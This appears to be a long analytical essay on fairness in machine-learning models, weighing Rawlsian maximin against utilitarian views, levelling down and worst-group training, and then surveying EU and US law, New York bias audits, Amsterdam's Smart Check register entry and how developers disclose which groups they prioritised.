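Under maximin, a model that finds 64% of cases in both groups would also rank above model X, although it would find only four more cases in A and 234 fewer in B. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, the economist Harsanyi (1975) considers this kind of result unacceptable. He imagines a doctor who has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy and would recover fully with the drug. The other is dying of cancer, and the drug would prolong his life by several months. Under the difference principle, the doctor would give the drug to the cancer patient because he is worse off.

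Rawls defended this priority by appealing to Kant's principle that we should treat people as ends and not merely as means. Harsanyi replies that refusing someone a resource they had no prior right to does not use them. If it did, putting one person's small need ahead of another's large need would use the person with the large need even more.

In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) distinguishes maximin as a standard of fairness from maximin as a rule for making decisions under uncertainty, and gives reasons for the standard that don't depend on the rule. This answers one of Harsanyi's arguments, that someone who always avoided the worst possible outcome could never cross a street. It doesn't answer his antibiotic example, because there the doctor knows what will happen to each patient. Harsanyi quotes Rawls's reply to that example, that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle"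 and so doesn't apply to how a doctor treats patients. Harsanyi objects that his examples don't depend on scale, since a whole country may have to decide whether scarce medical staff should first treat the patients who would benefit most or those who are most hopelessly ill.

Harsanyi seems right that scale alone can't settle the matter. A better defence is that extreme trade-offs may be rare in an economy. Rawls discusses the possibility that people's prospects are linked, so a change that helps the unskilled worker also helps the semi-skilled one. He accepts that the links may fail, and would still side with the worst-off if they did. Models often have no such links. In the lecture example, worst-group training helped A only by greatly increasing B's loss. Harsanyi's objection may therefore matter more for models than for economies. Rawls's reply doesn't help a designer who wants to use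 worst-group training in a hospital, because he says maximin isn't meant for decisions about patients.

Harsanyi accepts maximin as an approximation when people's gains are hard to compare in detail. If a study based on maximin put the best top tax rate at 50%, he would conclude that the best rate is no higher than that and probably a little lower. Worst-group training can provide a similar limit. In the lecture example, a designer who counts every person but gives more weight to groups with higher loss would choose a slope between the one from average-loss training and the one from worst-group training.

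Harsanyi and Rawls also disagree about what people would choose behind the veil. Harsanyi, who used the idea before Rawls did, assumes that people have an equal chance of being anyone. An ill person who could be any of the 1,000 would then choose model X, which has an 87% chance of finding their disease, over model Y, which has a 78.4% chance. Rawls assumes that people don't know the odds, and expects them to guard against ending up in the worst position.

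### Levelling down

The levelling-down objection is a different problem for equality. Suppose model Z finds 60% of cases in both groups. It finds no more cases in A than model X does, and 270 fewer in B. Someone who values only equality has to prefer Z to X, although Z is better for nobody. The objection relies on the idea that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. Most egalitarians avoid the problem because they value people's welfare as well as equality.

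Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that researchers on fair machine learning often act as if only equality mattered, usually without having chosen that view. They call this "strict egalitarianism by default". In their example, a model that predicts lung cancer misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers can classify more Black patients as high-risk, which finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms. Once further false alarms become unacceptable, the developers can still close the remaining gap by classifying some high-risk white patients as low-risk. The model then misses more cancers in white patients, and no Black patient benefits.

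Training methods produce this result because they are usually designed to equalise a rate while losing as little accuracy as possible. Changing the predictions the model is least sure of loses the least accuracy, and both groups have some of these. Making all the changes in the worse-served group would mean changing predictions that are more likely to be right.

Mittelstadt and colleagues ran sample code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. With both, the gap between groups closed partly because the better-served group's results got worse. One method, reweighing, reduced the gap in a credit dataset by improving results for women and worsening them for men. These tests don't show whether the men's loss was necessary for the women's gain. Developers often report only the size of the gap, so readers can't tell that one group's results got worse.

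As an alternative, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a minimum rate for every group, such as the smallest share of cancers that a model must find. Making another group worse off does not help meet this minimum. In a test on the Adult dataset, a standard collection of US census records, this approach raised women's rate of positive decisions to the men's level without changing the men's rate. However, accuracy was typically lower than with ordinary methods that reached the same gap between groups.

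However, a higher rate of positive decisions isn't always a benefit. More cancer alarms can lead to unnecessary treatment, and if a programme has a fixed number of places, giving more to one group leaves fewer for others. Developers who set a minimum still have to justify its level and show that reaching it helps the people concerned.

Levelling down can serve a good purpose. During a dispute over same-sex marriage, Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state's law was settled. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe this as a temporary step meant to bring marriage to more couples. By contrast, Jackson, Mississippi closed all its public swimming pools when it had to desegregate them. Both decisions treated everyone equally, but only Benton County was trying to extend the benefit. A developer might similarly hold back a model until it works acceptably for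 every group, but permanently making a cancer model worse for one group has no comparable purpose.

Worst-group training does not aim for equality, and in theory it leaves no group with a higher error than an equal-error rule would, so the levelling-down objection applies less to it. Harsanyi's objection still applies, because worst-group training can impose a large loss on one group for a tiny gain to another.

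### Why groups matter if justice concerns individuals

Theories of justice usually compare individuals, and a missed patient in B is as ill as one in A. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* argues that the patients' group still matters because no real system gives every individual what justice requires, and group criteria test whether its failures fall more heavily on some groups than others. They do not test whether the system is just overall.

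The paper illustrates this with six workers who earn between €10 and €60 an hour. In one case, members of groups A and B alternate from the lowest wage to the highest. In the other, the three members of B have the three lowest wages. Maximin treats the two cases as equally good because the lowest wage is €10 in both. But if the groups have similar talents and motivation, the second case suggests that members of B had worse opportunities. Conversely, a bank clerk who decides loans by tossing a coin favours neither group but ignores whether applicants can repay.

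A designer who accepts this argument needs one measure for individuals and another for groups. For maximin, the paper suggests averaging the results of the worst-off 5% of individuals, then checking whether members of each group are equally likely to be among them. The measure for individuals resembles the one used in CVaR training.

These measures do not settle the choice between models X and Y, because both miss more than 5% of the ill people. If being missed is the worst outcome, the worst-off 5% do equally badly under either model. Comparing groups favours Y, because group A has 10% of the ill people but 31% of the missed cases under X, compared with 17% under Y. However, Y misses 86 more people in total. The paper accepts that the two kinds of measure can conflict, and treats how to balance them as a moral question.

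A minimum for groups can also mislead if it applies to their averages. In another of the paper's examples, a group's average is above the minimum even though 95% of its members have slightly less than they need to survive, because the other 5% have far more than enough. A better test is the share of each group's members who have enough.

### Which groups have a claim

Past injustice is one reason to put a group first. If a hospital turned a group away for decades, it will have few records of that group's illnesses, and a model trained on the hospital's records may continue the harm. *COVID-19 double jeopardy* suggests using the veil of ignorance to think about how to allocate scarce medical resources in a society that already has such inequities. Someone who might turn out to belong to a wronged group would want the allocation to take that history into account.

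But the same history can distort the recorded labels. Giving those labels extra weight may then do the most harm to the groups with the strongest historical claim. Better labels, or predicting a different outcome, may help those groups more, as happened when researchers changed the US health-care algorithm to predict illness instead of cost.

History is also an imperfect guide to who needs help now, because some members of a wronged group are well off and some people outside it are in serious trouble. Need depends on what an error does to a person. If a welfare payment is delayed, one applicant might lose their home, while another could live on savings for a month. A designer who cares about need should weigh the consequences of errors as well as their frequency, but many datasets lack the information needed to do this.

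An error harms someone just as much when few people share their situation, so belonging to a small group doesn't weaken a person's complaint. But when a change helps four people and harms 90, almost every position except maximin gives some weight to those numbers. If every listed group gets equal protection, a group of 50 has as strong a claim as a group of 50,000, so the way a designer divides people into groups becomes very important.

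Using legally protected characteristics to define the groups makes it harder for designers to leave out an inconvenient group, because they didn't choose the list. But the list reflects the injustices that lawmakers have recognised so far and may omit poverty or a rare illness, so it is more convincing as a minimum than as a complete list of the groups that matter.

Looking at one characteristic at a time can also hide a disparity. Take four equally large groups with these error rates:

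| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| Migrants | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| All | 15% | 15% | 15% |

The model looks equally accurate for men and women, and for citizens and migrants, but its error rate is twice as high for migrant women as for migrant men. Migrant women have a reasonable complaint against a designer who checked sex and nationality only separately, as Amsterdam's adviser had warned. Dividing people into smaller groups can reveal such cases, but eventually the groups become too small to measure reliably.

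Some people whom a model serves badly will belong to no listed group. A speech recogniser might fail someone with a rare accent, or a hiring model might reject someone with an unusual career. Rawls argues that anyone who objects to social class determining people's prospects should also object to natural talent doing so, since both are morally arbitrary. Similarly, it is hard to see why a person's accent should count for less than their nationality if the error harms them just as much.

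A designer can reply that groups help to find patterns, and that one wrong prediction may be bad luck. This justifies testing by group, but it doesn't justify ignoring everyone else. It is also a poor answer to someone whose predictions are always wrong. That person needs a remedy that doesn't depend on belonging to a group, such as a human review of their case.

### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

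Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, tested what people choose when they don't know their own position. They recruited 2,508 people online for five studies and analysed data from 2,101 after excluding those who misunderstood the instructions. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees. The four fields ranged from sparse to dense, and participants expected a bonus of up to £1.50 that grew with their own harvest. In most of the studies, participants believed the other three players were people, but they were computer programs.

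Each participant chose one of two principles for an AI assistant that would help with the harvest:

- Help the players who were most disadvantaged at the start.
- Collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping the players with dense fields.

In half of the conditions, participants chose from behind a veil, before learning which field was theirs. In the rest, they already knew. The table shows how the veil changed the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged. For example, an odds ratio of 2.6 would raise the share of participants making that choice from 50% to 72%.

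| Study | People analysed | Version | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | Basic | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | 776 | Larger repeat of study 1 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 707 | Live game with a moving character | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | 213 | Participants knew the other players were programs | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | 196 | Principles called "A" and "B" | No significant effect |

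The larger studies give more reliable estimates, so the true effect is probably closer to 2 or 3 than to 9. Most people behind the veil chose to help the disadvantaged, though Harsanyi had predicted they would choose the highest total. That choice would also have given them the best average bonus, because they were assigned to fields at random.

Weidinger and colleagues then gave participants a new field, which meant that some would lose by repeating their choice, and asked whether they would choose the same way again. In study 2, among those who had chosen to help the disadvantaged, 66% of the people who chose behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. Among those who had chosen the highest total, the figures were 29% and 33%. The choice to help the disadvantaged was therefore more stable when people had made it behind the veil, although the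 second round was hypothetical.

The reasons for these choices are less clear. In study 1, whether people mentioned fairness accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitude to risk accounted for 6.5%. Political views accounted for even less. But participants gave their reasons only after choosing and seeing the result, so some may have been justifying a choice made for another reason. People also favoured the disadvantaged in study 4, where they knew no other person would benefit.

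Wording may also have mattered. The effect was not significant in study 5, where participants saw charts of the results but no description such as "most disadvantaged". Study 5 was small, but studies 1 and 4 were about the same size and found an effect. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people need a description in words to start reasoning about the moral question. Alternatively, the word "disadvantaged" itself may have encouraged participants to help.

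### Other options behind the veil

Participants in these studies could not choose a compromise between the two principles. Weidinger and colleagues report that earlier laboratory experiments by Frohlich and Oppenheimer found support for income distribution rules that combine a guaranteed minimum with a high total. Someone who preferred such a rule would have had to pick whichever principle seemed closer, so a vote for helping the disadvantaged doesn't show support for maximin.

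A person who wants every group to reach 60%, and then as many cases found as possible, would choose model X, even though maximin favours model Y. An experiment that offered only "help the worse-served group" and "find the most cases" might record this person as a supporter of either.

People in veil-of-ignorance experiments do not always favour the worst-off. Weidinger and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Huang, Greene and Bazerman titled *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*. What people choose may depend on the stakes and how the choice is set up.

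The harvest game also differs from worst-group training because the assistant added trees to some players' harvests and took none from the others, while worst-group training may raise the errors of people whom the model already serves well. People may be less willing to take something away than to withhold a bonus. The participants all lived in the UK, and they were choosing who should get more trees, a decision with much lower stakes than whose cancer a model should miss.

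### What popular choice can justify

Experiments like these can show which rules people would accept and whether people still accept those rules when they lose out. This can help a public body defend its choice. According to *COVID-19 double jeopardy*, studies suggest that people are highly suspicious of decision-makers who give utilitarian reasons, but more willing to accept an uncomfortable compromise when they consider it from behind a veil of ignorance.

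Popularity doesn't make a rule fair, though. If all 1,000 patients voted on models X and Y in their own interest, X would win by 900 to 100, and the patients in A could reasonably object that their small number was the problem in the first place. A veil of ignorance removes the bias of self-interest only if people set aside what they know about themselves, which is easier in a game about trees than in a decision about their own city. Weidinger and colleagues say their evidence can inform the moral question but not settle it.

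Participants in the harvest game also didn't have to decide who was disadvantaged, because the experimenters had already ranked the fields by how many trees they held. A hospital or city has no such ranking. It could ask the public which groups to compare and whether to compare them by income, health or error rates, but the people most affected may be too few to influence the answer. Asking them separately would at least show how much they think an error harms them, which a vote between two principles can't show.

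## Laws, registers and model reports: disclosing which groups were put first

People can object to a designer's choice of groups only if they know about it. From December 2027, EU law will require many developers to record much of this choice, though mostly in files for the authorities. The US has no general federal law requiring this, and since 2025 the federal government has worked against the legal doctrine that gives employers a reason to look for disparities.

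### What EU developers must examine

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest duties for high-risk systems, which include many that assess benefit claims, job applications or creditworthiness. Article 10 in the European Commission's current text of the Act requires developers of these systems to examine their data for biases that could threaten people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must take appropriate measures against any they find. The data must also be "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible.

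Developers must also state their assumptions about what the data measure. The developer of the US health-care algorithm would have had to disclose that it used the cost of care as a measure of the need for care. A reviewer would then have known what to test, though the disclosure alone wouldn't have proved the assumption false.

Article 10 doesn't name a fairness standard or rank groups. In the lecture example, a developer who had examined both groups could probably defend the slope from average-loss training, the one from worst-group training, or any slope in between.

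These duties don't apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives 2 August 2026 as the original start date for systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed it:

| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as welfare, hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
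| Systems covered by EU product-safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other older systems come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. A company that starts selling a hiring model in November 2027 could therefore avoid the data duties as long as it doesn't significantly change the design.

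### Collecting sensitive data to find a bias

Checking whether a model serves an ethnic group badly requires knowing who belongs to that group. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, generally forbids processing data about ethnicity, religion, health, sexual orientation and a few other "special categories". Sex, age and nationality are not special categories, but the GDPR's ordinary rules still cover them.

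Article 4a, which the 2026 regulation added to the AI Act, makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias. An earlier version covered only developers of high-risk systems. The new one also covers developers of other systems and organisations that use AI, but doesn't oblige them to look for bias. Anyone who relies on it must show that the sensitive data are strictly necessary and that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. They must also limit re-use, secure the data, deny other parties access, record their reasons and delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The exception already applies, so developers can prepare for the duties that start in 2027.

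These conditions are hard to apply to worst-group training. Group DRO needs a group label on every training record, but Just Train Twice trains without group labels, so a regulator might ask why the developer needed everyone's ethnicity. The developer could reply that Just Train Twice loses about half its worst-group accuracy on CelebA without group labels for choosing its settings. Whether collecting the data was lawful would then depend partly on evidence about training methods.

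Having to delete the data also causes difficulty. In Amsterdam, a gap that had closed in testing reopened in use. If the gap had been between ethnic groups, a developer who had deleted the ethnicity data after the test would have needed a new justification to collect them again. Separate thresholds for each group are even harder to reconcile with the rule, because applying them requires knowing every new person's group for as long as the system runs. Other parties are not allowed to see the data, so outside researchers would have to rely on totals, as Lighthouse did.

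Lawyers disagreed about the earlier version. According to a note from the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025), the GDPR prevails if the two laws conflict, but some lawyers thought its exception for "substantial public interest" might cover this use. The 2026 regulation supports their reading, since its preamble declares bias detection and correction a substantial public interest.

It doesn't settle what "strictly necessary" means. Davenport, the convenor of a European standards group, explains in the slides *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* that the committee left the earlier exception out of its data standard partly because it didn't know how to standardise that phrase.

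Even if the law lets a developer hold the data, it may not let them favour a group. *Processing special categories of personal data* (2026) examines whether the exception amounts to positive action, the EU's term for measures that help a disadvantaged group. The EU's Court of Justice limits such measures. In *Kalanke* (1995) it rejected a rule that automatically preferred women to equally qualified men, and in *Marschall* (1997) it accepted a similar rule that still let a man be chosen on individual grounds. If group weights count as positive action, full worst-group training looks uncomfortably like the rule in *Kalanke*, because it helps one group however much it harms the others. A developer who uses weights to undo a known error in the labels can argue more convincingly that they are only correcting a measurement.

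### Group weights under US law

US law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a trait such as race or sex, while disparate impact means using a neutral practice that harms one group much more than others. Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* traces disparate impact to the 1971 Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power*. Congress added it to Title VII, the main law on discrimination at work, in 1991.

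Weights used only in training are hard to classify because the finished model gives two applicants with the same features the same score, whatever their race, but race influenced which model the developer produced.

Critics and defenders of group weights can both cite *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, but added that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair chance. Critics can compare group weights to throwing out the results, since members of one group may lose out because the developer wanted to help another. Because training ends before anyone applies, defenders can instead compare the weights to designing a fair test in advance.

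The legal scholar Pauline Kim argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that many race-conscious ways of removing bias from a model are not disparate treatment, so no one has to defend them as affirmative action. Jason Bent, also a legal scholar, treats such methods as affirmative action in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020) and concludes that the law can allow them. Kim's argument seems stronger where weights remove a false pattern, as on Waterbirds, than where they only move errors from one group to another.

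Using separate thresholds for different groups is legally riskier than weighting the groups differently in training. Since 1991, Title VII has barred employers from using different cutoff scores for different races or sexes on employment tests, or otherwise altering the results on that basis.

Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by grouping the data differently. In experiments by Alloula and colleagues, grouping by the misleading cue and the outcome achieved most of the possible gain without using the second attribute, which was sex in the X-ray data. An employer who knew that a hiring model relied on an irrelevant cue could weight by that cue instead of by race. The employer would still need data on race to check whether this had worked.

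### Federal changes since 2025

In April 2025 President Trump signed *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), an executive order published in the Federal Register. It aims to end the use of disparate-impact liability as far as possible, on the ground that such liability pushes businesses into "racial balancing" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *President Trump Issues Executive Order Deprioritizing Disparate Impact Theory of Discrimination*, 2025). The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of civil-rights groups, rejects that reasoning in *Trump's Executive Order* and accuses the president of fundamentally misunderstanding the law.

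In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that guidelines from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, are unconstitutional. The department objected that employers could be liable for unequal outcomes regardless of their likely intent, which pressured them to discriminate by race. An official who accepts that argument would probably see racial weights in a hiring model as an example of such discrimination.

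The opinion binds only the EEOC and is not a court ruling or a change in legislation, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out. Workers can still bring private and state-law claims, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former agency leaders have called the opinion a risk to employers.

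An employer therefore risks a disparate-impact claim if it uses an unweighted model that rejects far more Black applicants, and a disparate-treatment claim from a rejected white applicant if it corrects the model with racial weights. Nobody can tell which group a model serves worst without testing for disparities, but the results create evidence for both claims. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for this kind of discrimination.

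The federal government may also soon collect less of this information. The EEOC has voted to propose ending employers' reports on the make-up of their workforce, according to Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*.

### New York City's fixed categories

New York City requires employers to measure disparities that the federal government is now less interested in. Since 2023, employers have needed a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor before they may use certain automated hiring tools, and they must publish a summary. For each category of applicants, the auditor calculates an impact ratio:

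selection rate for the category ÷ selection rate for the most-selected category.

For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each category that scores above the median. The categories are sex, seven categories of race and ethnicity, and the combinations of the two. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability.

The law fixes the categories, so employers can't leave out an inconvenient group. But the law takes those categories from the federal workforce report that the EEOC wants to abolish, so the city may have to define its own.

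Auditors may leave out a category with less than 2% of the people in the data, because a single decision can greatly change the result for a small category. Suppose the highest selection rate is 50% and a category has 15 people. If the tool selects six of them, the ratio of the category's selection rate to the highest rate is 0.80. If it selects five, the ratio is 0.67. But the exemption also allows the smallest groups, which average-loss training is most likely to neglect, to be left out of the audit.

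Levelling down can improve the ratio. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the women's ratio is 0.8. Rejecting more men until the tool selects 40% of both raises the ratio to 1 without selecting any more women. The law sets no minimum ratio, and the summary doesn't have to include errors or training weights.

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audit reports. Employers without one may not have broken the law, because they decide for themselves whether their tools fall under it.

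### What authorities and the public can read

EU authorities will be able to see much more than New York applicants can. *Annex IV*, in the European Commission's text, requires technical documentation to cover what a system optimises for, how people labelled the data, which trade-offs the developer made to comply with the Act and how accurate the system is for specific groups. A description of group DRO would fit under these headings, although the annex doesn't mention weights.

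Organisations that buy the system get instructions for use. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's text, requires these to cover performance for specific groups only "when appropriate". The public gets an entry in an EU database. *Annex VIII*, in the same text, has fields for the system's purpose, inputs and operating logic, but none for weights or results by group. Except in policing, migration and similar areas, the developer must also submit the instructions for use, so the public could see group results if the developer thought it appropriate to include them.

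Model cards are a voluntary alternative. Mitchell and colleagues proposed these short reports in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). In each card, developers explain which factors that could affect the model's performance, such as age or lighting, they report and why. They also give results for combinations of groups. In a sample card for a smile detector, these combined results show that it wrongly detects smiles on older men especially often. The template has no field for group weights, but a developer could easily add one.

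### The Smart Check entry

The Netherlands' public Algorithm Register lists government algorithms, including Amsterdam's Smart Check. The entry names the data sources, describes each stage of human review and links to the data protection assessment. The city writes that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process does on "almost all sensitive characteristics (such as age, country of birth and nationality)".

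"Almost all" implies at least one exception, but the city doesn't name it. The city also doesn't define equal treatment or give any error rates, although its staff later calculated several for Lighthouse. The entry leaves out the reweighting and its side effect on parents.

The city last changed the entry on 10 September 2025 and lists the model as out of use since September 2023, yet the text describes the pilot as still under way and promises a decision when it ends. The city probably wrote this text around the start of the pilot. If so, the claim about bias rests on the earlier tests and not on the live results, where the gaps for sex and nationality reversed. Readers also can't find out why the city stopped the project.

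### What a full disclosure would contain

A full disclosure would cover the six items below. The other columns show how much of each item existing forms of disclosure include.

| Item | EU technical documentation | New York audit summary | Smart Check entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups considered, including those rejected, and why | Assumptions about the groups a system is for | Categories fixed by law | Three examples |
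| Source of the labels | Labelling procedures, where relevant | No | "Historical data" |
| Measure of loss or error | Yes | Selection or scoring rates | No |
| Weight on each group | Only as a design choice or trade-off | No | No |
| Results for every group, before and after | Accuracy of the finished system | Rates for the finished tool | No |
| Who decided | No | No | No |

Results from before and after worst-group training matter because a single figure can leave out the harm to another group. The developer in the lecture example could truthfully announce that this training had cut the highest loss by about a third, without mentioning what happened to group B. Readers could see from the weights how much more each record in A counted than each record in B.

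No developer can test every group, but the list of rejected groups gives people something specific to ask about. If a developer admits to not having checked parents, for instance, and names whoever made that decision, parents know what to ask and whom to ask.

Publishing results for a very small group can reveal facts about its members, so a developer may have to combine groups or give ranges instead of exact figures. Officials may also worry that publishing details of a fraud model will help people evade checks, but this is a reason to withhold the features and thresholds, not the error rates by group.

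### When affected people help to choose

Disclosure after the fact still leaves developers to choose which groups come first. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues gave part of the choice to the people affected. They worked with a Pittsburgh charity that takes surplus food to organisations serving people in need. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff compared pairs of possible recipients, which differed in features such as distance and local poverty. The researchers modelled each person's choices and used the models to cast votes on where each donation should go. The process improved food distribution and exposed inconsistencies in the charity's own decisions.

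Choosing between error rates is more abstract than choosing who gets a box of food. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues tried to make it more concrete in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021). Parents and social workers explored a model's data and predictions on a screen while interviewers asked what seemed fair or unfair. Both studies suggest that people without technical training can give a view on trade-offs. Neither tested whether they would accept worst-group training once they saw its drawbacks.

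People can also be consulted without having a say in the outcome. Amsterdam listened to its Participation Council about age but went ahead with the pilot against the council's wishes.

### Audits that begin after the objective is fixed

Publishing group results can make a bad objective look acceptable. In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) argue that an audit may certify an unequal policy if it starts after an institution has chosen its goal. Their main example is the health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of need. They want audits to identify who chose the objective, which alternatives those people considered and what would happen without automation.

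The objection is a good one, because low losses for every group would not have revealed that mistake. But it mainly supports auditing more and starting sooner, since Obermeyer and colleagues found the mistake through their own audit. Before training, a developer could publish the source of the labels, the measure of loss and the proposed groups, while they are still easy to change, and add the weights and results later. Annex IV requires developers to document what a system optimises for, but not which other goals they rejected.

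### Disclosure and the right to contest

Disclosure may change little if nobody can act on it. Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to check that people can challenge the data about them, reach a responsible human and get a timely remedy. *Article 86*, in the European Commission's text, entitles a person significantly affected by a high-risk system to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but not to a different decision. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), says explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. According to an article published by AlgoSoc, the Article 86 right will probably have a limited practical effect, partly because the GDPR already contains a similar one.

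Some bodies can act for a whole group. The 2026 regulation confirms that national authorities enforcing equality law can obtain documentation about a system through the regulator that supervises it. If the documentation includes the groups, the weights and the results, such an authority could challenge the system's design instead of one decision at a time.

An explanation of one person's result can't show whether a model wrongly flags one group more often than another. Suppose Smart Check had wrongly flagged a full-time parent in Amsterdam. An official could have explained accurately how her assets and address had raised her score, and she could have corrected any mistakes in her file. But she couldn't have learned from her file that the model was more likely to wrongly flag parents than people without children. To complain about that, she would have needed the results for both groups.
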